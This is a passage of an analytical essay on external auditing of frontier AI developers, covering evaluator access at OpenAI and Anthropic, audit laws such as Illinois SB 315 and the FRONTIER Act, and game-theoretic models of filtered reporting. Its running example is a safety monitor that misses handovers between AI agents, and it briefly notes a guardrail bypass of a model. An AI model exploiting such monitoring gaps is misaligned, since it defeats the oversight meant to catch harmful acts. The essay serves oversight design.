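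The assessors' own standards support part of this criticism. METR wrote in October that independent researchers experimenting on unreleased models should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo also wants employee-level access, including to all the data, logs and documentation it would need if a developer tried to hide unfavourable information. Apollo considers OpenAI's consent to a public explanation of the terms and their limits an essential part of the agreement. Without that consent, outsiders would have had little basis for this dispute.

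OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek formal statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

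The reply is partly fair. The industry had no agreed standard in November, and access to training records and intermediate checkpoints goes well beyond testing a finished model from outside. But OpenAI could draw on detailed proposals published before the announcement, including the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, Apollo's principles and METR's October proposal. The lack of a standard also does not explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised. Employee-like access is a fairly clear benchmark, since OpenAI knows what its own safety researchers can open and whom they can message.

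Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists and rates the four organisations highly, but thinks it fails to meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord without mentioning the stronger September promise. OpenAI may still treat this phase as a bridge to fuller access. The terms of the next agreements would be a useful sign, especially whether assessors can follow a problem into another training run or speak to an employee without asking first.

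The shortfall in access matters more to the argument for confidentiality than it would in a dispute about full publication, because under confidentiality the public gives up evidence in return for auditors having more access. OpenAI has kept the right to ask for evidence to be removed. If the access it gives auditors is narrow, readers lose that evidence and get only a slightly better judgement in return, as in the example where the auditor improved only from 70% to 75%.

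### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic promised permanent access before OpenAI did, but TecnoAndroid judged in November that OpenAI seemed to be the first to put the promises into practice. When Anthropic chose Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September, it had not even decided what evaluators could see.

In October, Anthropic was letting familiar auditors control their reports but reserved the right to approve reports from new auditors. It told Reuters that this right applies while new reviewers learn how its models operate and the two sides build a working relationship. OpenAI said that it does not seek approval over full texts and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. The terms of its summer pilot with METR and Redwood had not allowed them to disclose this.

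On paper, an established auditor has more freedom at Anthropic than Apollo has at OpenAI, and a new one may have less. Anthropic's worry about newcomers is understandable, since an auditor who misreads an unfamiliar system can do damage with a confident mistake. A right to correct facts would address most of that worry. A right of approval goes further, and it is especially harmful when a report gives only conclusions, because readers have no evidence to check them against. Anthropic could have this right over Faculty, its first permanent outside evaluator, if it treats Faculty as new.

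Some evidence suggests that familiar auditors really are free to publish their conclusions. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own AI research. NPR reports that the assessment raised concerns in the field about how close the leading companies are to AI that can build more powerful AI without people, and that some of those worried called for new regulation. A developer with a veto might well have preferred a less alarming assessment.

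Two protective measures that companies and auditors were discussing in October could make the bargain worse for everyone. One would have employees watch embedded teams as they work, as OpenAI did on site during the summer pilot, but staff may speak less openly with a colleague in the room. The other would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If that rule applied to whole organisations, METR could not be embedded at OpenAI and Anthropic together, and few other organisations could take its place. Applying the rule only to individual evaluators would protect secrets almost as well and still let one organisation audit several developers.

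## The case for reporting to a government body

A regulator could read the evidence that a conclusion-only public report leaves out. A developer that considers its monitor's 15% miss rate too sensitive to publish could still send the number to officials who must keep it confidential. Those officials could judge for themselves whether the monitor was fairly described as "adequate".

A regulator could also compare companies. A board sees only its own company's audits, and the public sees only the unredacted parts. Even METR, which saw confidential evidence from four developers, avoided obvious comparisons in public. If a regulator received full reports on the same four companies and learned that three of them monitor what second agents do while the fourth does not, it would know that such monitoring is feasible and which company to question about it.

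A regulator with the right powers could also make the fourth company answer, by setting a deadline for a reply and fining the company for missing it. An auditor whose finding is ignored can only complain to the board or the public. These benefits depend on what the law requires to be reported to the regulator, and most of the rules adopted so far require less reporting than these benefits would take.

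| Regime | Who receives the auditor's findings | Deadline | What can follow | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office, through the developer's model report | When the model goes on the EU market | Demands for information or for measures against a risk | In effect for companies that signed |
| Illinois SB 315 | The state and the public, both in redacted form | 30 days after the developer receives the report | Fines for breaches of the Act | Law, with audits from 2028 |
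| California SB 813 | No state body | None | None | Law, but voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | The Commerce Department, prosecutors and the public | 30 days after the developer receives the report | Fines for breaches of the Act | Bill in committee |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The Commerce Department, in full | Same time as the developer, at least every six months | A compulsory reply and, in an emergency, an order to stop | Bill in committee |

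### Europe, Illinois and California

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. The developer reports on the model's most serious risks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and includes the outside evaluators' reports if available. The Commission can then ask for more documents, evaluate the model itself or require the developer to reduce a risk.

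This gives a regulator with real powers a confidential report, but the report comes from the developer, and the Code gives the auditor no separate way to report to the AI Office. In addition, Appendix 3.5 concerns evaluations of models, so it may not cover a test of the monitor that watches a company's internal agents.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given the senior staff responsible for safety enough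 power.

The developer has 30 days from receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the developer must also send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The state therefore routinely receives no more than the public does, although a regulator's main advantage is that it can see more. The developer keeps the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years, and an investigator could presumably demand it. But an official who reads only that the monitor "missed some staged acts" may see no reason to investigate.

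The consequences of a bad report are also limited. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists failures that can lead to fines, including not obtaining an audit, not sending the required documents and not following the developer's own frontier AI framework (its published plan for managing catastrophic risks). Rejecting an auditor's recommendation is not on that list. A developer whose framework promised only to monitor its agents might comply even if its monitor misses every handover.

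Illinois officials will be able to compare the audit with the developer's own reports. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the emergency management agency will receive the developer's summary of risks from internal AI use every three months, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours. If the developer wrote in four consecutive summaries that its monitoring was sound and the auditor then found an unmonitored class of activity, the agency could ask why, but only if the finding had not been redacted.

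California regulates AI auditors without collecting their findings. SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each IVO reports annually to the agency and the legislature, but only on its methods, governance and funding. The Act does not require developers to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm, a court may treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive.

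Earlier drafts went much further. One version, included in the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had state-designated bodies certify models, withdraw certificates and tell the attorney general each year whether measures against AI risks were adequate. A certified developer would have gained a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care. The legislature removed both the certification and the presumption.

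The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Under an earlier version summarised by Legiplex, auditors delivered their reports to the companies they audited. The state could therefore have disciplined auditors for bad work without necessarily learning what any audit had found.

### The FRONTIER Act and licensed auditors

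The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closest to the full case for government reporting. It would give most of the technical work to licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under the IVO model, the government sets an outcome and licenses private organisations, which compete to check whether developers achieve it. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's "private governance", which Fathom turned into model legislation. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help developers in court without fully shielding them.

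Supporters value the design's flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation prefers it to writing detailed technical standards into law, because models and good practice keep changing. Fathom (2026) stresses that the government can revoke a licence if a verifier's work proves inadequate in practice.

The bill has two levels of audit. Large developers, with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years and revenue above $50 million, would undergo a yearly check on whether they follow their own framework, much as in Illinois. Under one clause, the Commerce Department would receive a redacted report, but another clause requires the developer to give the department an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

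Very large developers, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and revenue above $5 billion, would also have to hire an IVO to judge whether their framework and safeguards are adequate, so following a weak framework would not be enough. The IVO would send its full report simultaneously to the developer and to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post. Its lead assessor would certify that the report omits nothing material.

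If an IVO reported the gap in the invented monitor, the schedule would run as follows:

- Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
- Within another 7 days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
- By day 30, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings together with that opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the original report.

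Simultaneous delivery stops the developer from softening a report before officials read it. An IVO should still check its facts with the engineers before sending it, or the regulator would receive the 18% miss rate, which included tests from an outage, instead of the corrected 15%.

The public might learn very little about the monitor, because the bill allows redactions to protect a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", and a monitor is one. However, the bill names an arbiter for disputed redactions, which the public terms of OpenAI's agreement with Apollo don't. If the Under Secretary or a participating attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary must rule on it within 30 days and may read the full text in private. The IVO has no right to start this review itself, which seems an odd omission, since it knows best what was redacted.

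The bill also gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems in writing. The Under Secretary must revoke its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This should discourage an IVO from being lenient with the developer that chose and pays it. It might also encourage an IVO to list every conceivable weakness, which would make a serious problem, such as an unmonitored agent, harder for officials to find.

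The bill is weakest after the developer replies. If the developer promises to repair the monitor in a year and the IVO says this is inadequate, the Under Secretary can order another assessment to check progress, but the bill does not list refusing the repair as a violation. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model only over an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of serious harm to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. A gap in a monitor would probably not qualify until an agent had begun to exploit the gap.

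Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to press companies to close gaps earlier. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead authors, outlined revisions on 19 November that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. That power would matter more than any refinement of the reporting schedule, because a developer could no longer read a finding and decline to act on it.

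The bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows it pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and if it does not pass before the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte.

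The version introduced in July would also bar states from imposing new audit duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names Illinois' SB 315 among the laws the clause targets, so Congress could override Illinois' audit requirement before the first audit takes place. The November revisions would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal bill does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

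### Escalation under a voluntary agreement

Until a law like this passes, an auditor inside an American developer can report to the government only under the terms of a private contract or as a whistleblower. Charnock and colleagues would have auditors report to the government only as a last resort, so officials would hear about the monitor only if the responsible executive and the board had both left the gap open.

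An agreement has to define the trigger for escalation before there are any findings, because a developer in trouble will dispute whether a finding is "serious". A workable clause might let the auditor escalate when it has found a class of harmful acts that the monitor never flags and the board has not approved a repair within 30 days. This deadline gives the developer a reason to act quickly, but it is too long for immediate danger, for which the 72-hour limit in the FRONTIER Act is a better model. The auditor should be able to decide by itself whether the trigger has been met. If it first needed the developer to confirm a fact, as Apollo does before publishing what OpenAI's employees tell it, the developer could stop the escalation by not responding.

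The agreement should also name the recipient. An episode from June 2026 shows why. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a paper from the think tank Third Way, recounts how another company found a way around the guardrails of Anthropic's Fable 5 model and alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. The government then issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. It later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. A named office that already knew the model and had the auditor's earlier reports could have judged the warning in context.

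The developer can agree in advance to let that office receive certain records as evidence and to let officials read the rest on the developer's premises. The agreement can also give the developer a copy of whatever the auditor sends, so that it can correct errors. However, a contract between developer and auditor cannot bind the government to secrecy. American freedom-of-information law protects confidential business information, but an agency or a court decides what qualifies. The FRONTIER Act would exempt IVO reports outright from disclosure under that law.

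### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that the government has the staff to use the findings it receives. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models that American developers submit voluntarily. Sexton considers its $15 million budget too small for systematic assessment and wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year. A LessWrong post makes a related complaint in its title, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. The bill introduces the Under Secretary in a definition, then gives this official 180 days to write three sets of rules.

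The number of reports could be manageable. If six companies counted as very large, the Under Secretary would receive about twelve regular reports a year. Licensing also leaves the testing to the IVOs, but officials still have to recognise a poor test. A weak agency could notice that a developer replied three days late but miss that the IVO had staged no handovers between agents. I think this is the most serious near-term objection to government reporting, and also the one that funding can most plausibly fix.

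Government files can also leak, and a collection of reports on every leading developer's weaknesses would attract spies and criminals. The FRONTIER Act requires a secure method of submission, but its rules on who holds copies are less careful. State attorneys general could opt in to receive assessment reports, and one clause appears to offer them the full reports while another sends them redacted ones. The exemption from disclosure under the federal information law covers material sent to the Under Secretary, so the disclosure of copies in state offices would presumably depend on state law. Congress could fix this by letting states see the conclusions and keeping technical details in a confidential annex for officials who need them. For example, the regulator needs to know that the monitor misses every handover, but few people in government need to know how to exploit that gap.

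Political pressure is harder to guard against. Sexton notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had capabilities similar to Fable 5's but drew a very different response, and he asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after their earlier dispute. He hopes private IVOs could insulate decisions from the White House, but points out that under the bill the Secretary of Commerce still makes them. The bill does offer some protection against an arbitrary order. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order expires after 45 days, a final order requires written findings and expires after 90 days, and the developer can demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. Courts can then review it.

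These safeguards offer less protection against the opposite abuse, in which a Secretary ignores a warning about a favoured company. Congress would receive each emergency order, but a referral that led to no order might leave no public record. Requiring the Secretary to give Congress a written reason for declining a referral would be a simple remedy.

The last objection is that developers will show less to an auditor who must report to the government. This objection is strongest where audits are voluntary, since a developer can choose not to invite an auditor. A legal duty to give access weakens the objection. The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to give IVOs unredacted records and access to staff, with fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing. The IVO would have to describe in its report any material limit on its access.

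Even a law that compels developers to hand over logs can't make an engineer volunteer that a safety monitor was off for two weeks in May. Staff may stop sharing such information if they expect all of it to reach the Commerce Department. Reporting only unresolved concerns to the government would do less damage than automatic reporting, because the engineer could expect the company to have a chance to deal with the outage first. Some developers could also host two kinds of auditor, a licensed one that reports to the government on a schedule and an embedded one that does so only when a serious problem remains unresolved. The embedded auditor would probably hear more from staff, and the licensed auditor would give officials a way to notice if the embedded one had heard too little.

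## The case for an intermediary that filters or blurs reports by a fixed rule

Full reporting to a regulator may lead the informed party to stay silent. Economists who study advice have worked out a remedy in which an intermediary hears the full account and passes on less of it, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. The informed party then has less to fear from telling the truth, so the regulator may learn more from the blurred report than it would from a dishonest one passed on in full.

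Most of this work concerns cheap talk, which is communication that costs nothing, binds no one and cannot be checked by the receiver. In MIT OpenCourseWare's 2024 lecture *Cheap Talk*, the receiver cannot promise how it will respond to a message, the sender cannot commit to a disclosure policy, and the truth does not limit what the sender can say. The auditor in these models therefore runs no tests, knows only what the developer tells it, and contributes only through how it passes that information on. Real auditors do run tests, which may change the conclusions a good deal, but the mechanism is easiest to see without them.

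### A messenger that loses half the good news

*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) traces the idea to a game in Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook, in which one player writes to another by a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The unreliable pigeon lets the players communicate and leaves both better off, whereas they could not communicate at all with a reliable one. Myerson's *Incentive Constraints and Optimal Communication Systems* (1987) had already shown that communication sometimes needs noise, using an example he credits to the economist Joseph Farrell.

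In this version of the game, an auditor takes the pigeon's place. A developer knows whether its safeguard is sound or flawed, and the regulator considers the two equally likely. The regulator can allow a full release, allow a conditional release (for example, to a limited set of customers), or hold the model back. The table lists the developer's payoff first, then the regulator's.

| Regulator's decision | Safeguard is sound | Safeguard is flawed |
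|---|---|---|
| Release | 2, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Conditional release | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Hold | −1, 0 | 0, 3 |

The regulator wants to release a model if its safeguard is sound and hold it if the safeguard is flawed, and it finds conditional release tolerable in both cases. A developer with a sound safeguard wants full release. A developer with a flawed one prefers conditional release, perhaps because full release would end in a public failure, but it would choose full release over a hold. If the regulator learns nothing, it chooses conditional release, which is worth 2 to it, while full release and a hold are each worth 1.5 on average.

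Suppose the developer reports to the regulator directly. If the regulator believed the report, it would allow release when the developer said "sound" and hold the model when the developer said "flawed". A developer with a flawed safeguard would get 0 for honesty and 1 for lying, so it would lie, and a regulator that foresees this ignores the report. The developer would admit the flaw if the regulator responded with a conditional release instead of a hold. But if only developers with flawed safeguards admit a flaw, the regulator does better by holding the model, so this arrangement fails too. The regulator therefore chooses conditional release whatever the developer reports, and gets a payoff of 2.

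Now suppose the developer reports privately to an auditor. If the developer says "flawed", the auditor sends the regulator nothing. If the developer says "sound", the auditor tosses a coin and sends the regulator an "all clear" on heads and nothing on tails. The regulator knows this rule but does not see how the coin lands.

As long as developers are honest, an all clear can only come from a sound safeguard, and the regulator releases the model. Silence is ambiguous. In four average cases, one brings an all clear, one is a sound safeguard whose coin came down tails, and two are flawed, so a third of the silent cases are sound. At those odds a hold is worth 3 × 2/3 = 2 to the regulator, exactly as much as conditional release, and it can just as well impose conditions. (If the auditor passed on 49% of the all clears instead of 50%, the regulator would strictly prefer conditions.)

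With the intermediary in place, developers do better by reporting honestly. A developer that admits a flaw is certain to get a conditional release, which is worth 2 to it. If it lied, it would get a full release half the time and a conditional release the other half, for an average of 1.5. A developer with a sound safeguard averages 1 by saying so and would get 0 by denying it. The regulator's average rises from 2 to 2.25, because it receives 3 in a quarter of cases and 2 in the rest. Compared with direct talk, the developer with a sound safeguard gains and the one with a flawed safeguard gets the same as before.

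If the auditor passed on more than half of the all clears, even just 51%, the regulator's average would fall back to 2. With honest developers, passing on a share *q* would give the regulator an average of 2 + *q*/2. But the share of sound models among the cases the auditor doesn't report would be (1 − *q*)/(2 − *q*), which falls below a third once *q* exceeds one half. The regulator would then hold every model it heard nothing about. A developer would get 0 for admitting a flaw and *q* for lying about it, so every developer would claim its model was sound.

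A rule of this kind is easy to break by accident. If the auditor examined the same safeguard twice and tossed a coin each time, a sound safeguard would earn at least one all clear three times out of four. After two silences, the regulator would put the chance that the safeguard was sound at one in five, and it would hold the model. Two auditors tossing separate coins would cause the same problem. The auditor should toss once for each safeguard and tell nobody the result. Privately telling the regulator that a silent case was sound would help in that case, but if the regulator came to expect such hints, it would treat silence without a hint as proof of a flaw.

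The regulator can raise its average above 2.25 with a rule that uses three messages. The auditor sends "all clear" after two thirds of the reports of soundness, "problem" after one third of the reports of a flaw, and "unresolved" in every other case. An unresolved case is again sound one time in three, so the regulator can impose conditions, and it now makes its ideal decision in half of all cases. Its average rises to 2.5, compared with 3 if it knew the truth for certain, and no rule can do better while the auditor relies on what the developer tells it.

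The richer rule gains its extra quarter of a point by making developers with flawed safeguards worse off. They average 4/3 under this rule, whether or not they lie, and would get 2 without an auditor. Such developers would never volunteer, so the richer rule works only if the law requires them to take part. The coin toss could work among volunteers, because it leaves no developer worse off than having no auditor.

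### Why the third option matters

The example depends on the option of conditional release. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), in *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk*, prove that when the receiver has only two possible actions, an intermediary cannot improve on direct conversation for either side. If the regulator in the example could only release or hold, every developer would want release and would give whichever report made it more likely. Arieli and colleagues add that even with two actions, an intermediary can sometimes greatly benefit a third party whose welfare depends on the decision. In principle, that third party could be the public.

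Two actions can be enough if lying has some downside for the sender. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) gives the example of a chief operating officer deciding whether to close a local branch, which has a two-in-three chance of being viable. The branch manager knows whether it is viable and wants it kept open regardless. The manager would prefer to buy new equipment only if the branch is viable, but would buy it anyway if that kept the branch open.

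If the chief operating officer watches the purchases directly, the manager makes the same choice whether or not the branch is doomed, and the officer decides correctly only two times in three. A go-between can watch instead, reporting "fine" whenever the manager invests and otherwise reporting "bad" half the time and "fine" the other half. The manager of a doomed branch then no longer gains by wasting money on equipment, and the officer is right five times in six. Whitmeyer notes that the go-between could be an external auditor. The example is closer to a developer that must spend money to make a safeguard look sound than to one that only has to say it is sound.

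### How much a filter is worth when risk is a matter of degree

Safety is usually a matter of degree, and the standard model of cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, allows for this. Suppose a model's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows it. The regulator wants to permit a level of deployment equal to that number. The developer always wants a level higher by *b*, which is called the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the level it wants and the level the regulator permits.

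The developer cannot credibly report an exact number, because it would add *b* to the truth. It can sometimes credibly report a broad category, because exaggerating would then mean claiming the next category up, and the regulator might permit more than even the developer wants. With a bias of 0.10, the developer can truthfully say whether safety is above or below 0.30. The regulator permits 0.15 after "below" and 0.65 after "above". A developer at exactly 0.30 wants 0.40, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference. A developer slightly below 0.30 prefers the lower level and has no reason to lie.

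Each category has to be 4*b* wider than the one beneath it, so a larger bias leaves room for fewer categories. The developer can use *N* categories only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the regulator's average loss as 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3. The first term is the loss with *N* equal categories, and the second is the loss added by their unequal widths. At a bias of 0.25 or more, only one category is left and the developer can say nothing useful. The regulator then permits 0.5 every time and loses 1/12, or about 0.0833, on average.

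*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) shows that, in this model, a neutral intermediary that does not check the developer's report can at best reduce the regulator's loss to *b*(1 − *b*)/3 when the bias *b* is 0.5 or less. Above 0.5, no intermediary can help. If the regulator instead commits in advance to a rule for its own decisions, the best rule lets the developer choose any level up to a cap of 1 − *b*. The regulator's average loss is then *b*² − 4*b*³/3 when the bias is 0.5 or less.

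| Bias | Loss with direct talk | Loss with the best intermediary | Reduction | Loss if the regulator commits to a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | under 1% | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 3% | 0.0087 |
| 0.125 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 | none | 0.0130 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 12% | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 25% | 0.0417 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 4% | 0.0747 |

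The intermediary helps most at a bias of 0.25, where the conflict is just severe enough to stop direct talk altogether. Even there, the regulator's typical error (the square root of the loss) falls only from about 0.29 to 0.25. At a bias of 0.10, the improvement would be hard to notice.

Two other remedies reduce the loss more than a filter does. Cutting the bias from 0.20 to 0.10 would lower the loss under direct talk from 0.0608 to 0.0308, while the best filter at 0.20 lowers it only to 0.0533. A regulator that can commit in advance to how it will use reports also does better than one that relies on a filter, in every row of the table, because developers have less reason to shade the truth when they know their candour won't be used against them. The theory therefore supports a filter mainly for regulators that must keep their discretion and can do little about the developer's motives.

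When the bias is below 0.125, the two sides can do exactly as well as the best intermediary with two rounds of conversation. In the scheme that Goltsman and colleagues describe, the developer first says whether safety is above some threshold. At the same moment, both sides send each other random messages, which together determine whether a developer above the threshold will say more. Neither side can rig the result alone. Between 0.125 and 0.5, no conversation with a set number of rounds can match the intermediary, so this is the range in which a third party adds something the two sides cannot produce themselves.

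### How noise helps, and why it sometimes can't

Blume and colleagues show how an occasional lost message produces the gain. With the same bias of 0.10 and one message in 126 going missing, developers with safety below 0.04 send nothing, those between 0.04 and 0.32 send one message, and those above 0.32 send another. A regulator that hears nothing is probably dealing with a very unsafe model, but it may be a safer one whose message was lost. The regulator therefore permits 0.10, although it would permit only 0.02 if it knew the silence was deliberate. The higher level makes developers with the least safe models willing to separate themselves from the others by staying silent, so the regulator gets three categories instead of the two that direct talk allowed.

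With those three categories, the regulator's loss would be 0.0280 if no messages went missing. Missing messages raise it to 0.0285. It rises further to 0.0300 because the regulator can't tell which silences are accidental, but this is still below the 0.0308 loss under direct reporting.

The best amount of noise grows with the severity of the conflict, though not steadily. By the formula in *Noisy talk*, the intermediary should lose no messages at a bias of 0.125, about 6% at 0.20 and 10% at 0.25. When the two sides want the same thing, noise only loses information, because the developer would have told the truth anyway.

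The best intermediary does no better than direct talk at a bias of 0.125 because direct talk already gives the developer with the least safe model, at 0, what it wants. That developer wants the regulator to permit a level equal to the bias, and Goltsman and colleagues prove that a rule is the best possible exactly when the developer gets that level. Direct talk gives it 0.15 when the bias is 0.10, which is too much, and 0.05 when the bias is 0.20, which is too little. Noise corrects both errors. When the bias is 0.125, direct talk divides the scale at 0.25 and the regulator answers the lower message with 0.125, so there is no error to correct. The same happens whenever the bias equals 1/(2*N*²), that is, at 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on. At other biases, the gap between direct talk and the best intermediary is (2*N*²*b* − 1)²/(12*N*²), by Jain and Roy's formula.

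These values depend on the even spread of safety levels and the squared losses, but the broader result depends less on them. Blume and colleagues find that noise can also help when losses are proportional to the distance, and that some messages can be far less reliable than others, as long as a few are reliable enough. For much more general preferences, they find that noise makes some communication possible when bias is just large enough to prevent it in direct talk.

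### Random noise, coarse categories and deliberate omission

An auditor could blur a report by randomizing part of it, rounding it into broad grades, or deciding case by case what to leave out. The argument above supports only randomization.

An auditor might reduce the developer's account to a traffic-light summary of "red" or "green". Goltsman and colleagues point out that an intermediary that only relays or censors one informed party's report adds nothing in this model, because that party could have censored the report itself. Suppose the bias is 0.10 and the auditor sets the line at 0.50, so that the regulator permits 0.25 after "red" and 0.75 after "green". A developer at 0.45 wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so it tells the auditor that it is above the line. Developers report honestly only if the line is at 0.30, and they could have used that line without an auditor.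 Coarse grades may still be easier to read or better at protecting secrets. Goltsman and colleagues also acknowledge that censoring can be useful when the intermediary combines private information from both sides, which neither side could do alone.

Coarse categories can make developers more candid if they blur something other than the developer's own report. Jain and Roy study a company whose regional manager knows the local conditions and wants to expand more than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong. Headquarters can commission a demand forecast that both will see before the manager gives advice. In their main example, an exact forecast would let the manager make five credible distinctions after bad news about demand and none after good news. A deliberately vaguer forecast allows four after one of its two possible announcements and two after the other, and headquarters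 does better overall. A regulator might likewise publish only a broad outlook for the AI market before it asks developers about their safeguards. The gains are moderate, since in Jain and Roy's calculations such vague forecasts reduce headquarters' loss by at most about 10%.

Deliberately omitting bad news would fail in the safeguard example. If the auditor always passed on an all clear and left out every admission of a flaw, the regulator would know that silence meant a flaw and would hold the model, so the developer would go back to lying. The coin works because it sometimes makes the auditor withhold good news, so the regulator can't be sure that silence means a flaw.

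Discretionary omission is also unpredictable. A developer deciding whether to be candid needs to know beforehand how the auditor will treat an admission, and the regulator needs to know how often the auditor will say nothing about a sound safeguard. Redactions that a developer requests after reading the draft provide neither kind of information. Security or trade secrecy may justify them, but the theory of noisy communication does not.

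### An intermediary with interests of its own

The auditor needs something to hold it to its rule, because an auditor that cares about good decisions will want to tell the regulator about a sound safeguard once the developer has reported it, whatever the result of the random draw. Corrao and Dai (2026) note in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* that an algorithm or a procedure fixed in advance can serve as the intermediary. Software that makes the random draw and deletes the result would remove the temptation, provided no person at the auditor also hears the developer's report.

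*Communication via a strategic mediator* (Maxim Ivanov, 2010) shows that an intermediary that follows no fixed rule and simply pursues its own interests can serve the receiver as well as the best neutral one, provided its interests are suitable. A case from the Crawford and Sobel model shows how this works.

With a bias of 0.25, direct talk conveys nothing. Under the best rule, the developer tells the auditor whether safety is above or below 1/6. The auditor always passes on "below" but changes "above" to "below" 10% of the time. The regulator permits 0.25 after "below" and about 0.58 after "above", and its loss is 0.0625, as shown in the table.

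An auditor can replace the rule if it is stricter than the regulator and always wants the regulator to permit 1/6 less than the regulator would like. When this auditor hears "above", it wants a level of about 0.42. That is halfway between 0.25 and 0.58, the levels its two messages lead to, so it is indifferent between the messages and willing to mix them in the proportions of the best rule. When it hears "below", it wants the lowest level it can get and sends the message that leads to 0.25. The opposite biases of the developer and the auditor produce the right amount of noise without any commitment.

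The auditor's strictness does not have to be exact. If the auditor wanted the regulator to permit 0.15 less instead of 0.167, the parties could settle into a slightly different pattern with a loss of 0.0633. The scheme would fail if the auditor shared the regulator's aims, because the auditor would then always pass on a true "above". It would also fail if the auditor favoured the developer, as one that depends on the developer's fees might. In either case, the noise would disappear and the developer would no longer have a reason to be honest.

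Ivanov's result shows that an intermediary need not be impartial, but it is a weak basis for designing an institution. An auditor that is indifferent between two messages has no reason to choose one of them exactly 90% of the time. The regulator would also have to know how strict the auditor is to interpret its messages. A published rule with a random draw seems easier to trust, and easier to inspect if anyone suspects that the auditor has departed from it.

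### Where filtering stops working

Corrao and Dai study senders whose aims do not depend on the truth, such as a seller who wants as many sales as possible whatever the product is like. They show that an intermediary can improve on direct talk for such a sender only if raising the receiver's opinion helps the sender over some range and hurts it over another. A developer that always gains when the regulator thinks better of its safeguard does not meet this condition, so a filter would not improve on direct talk. The auditor would have no outcome with which to reward an honest admission, because every developer would give whichever report leads to the better opinion.

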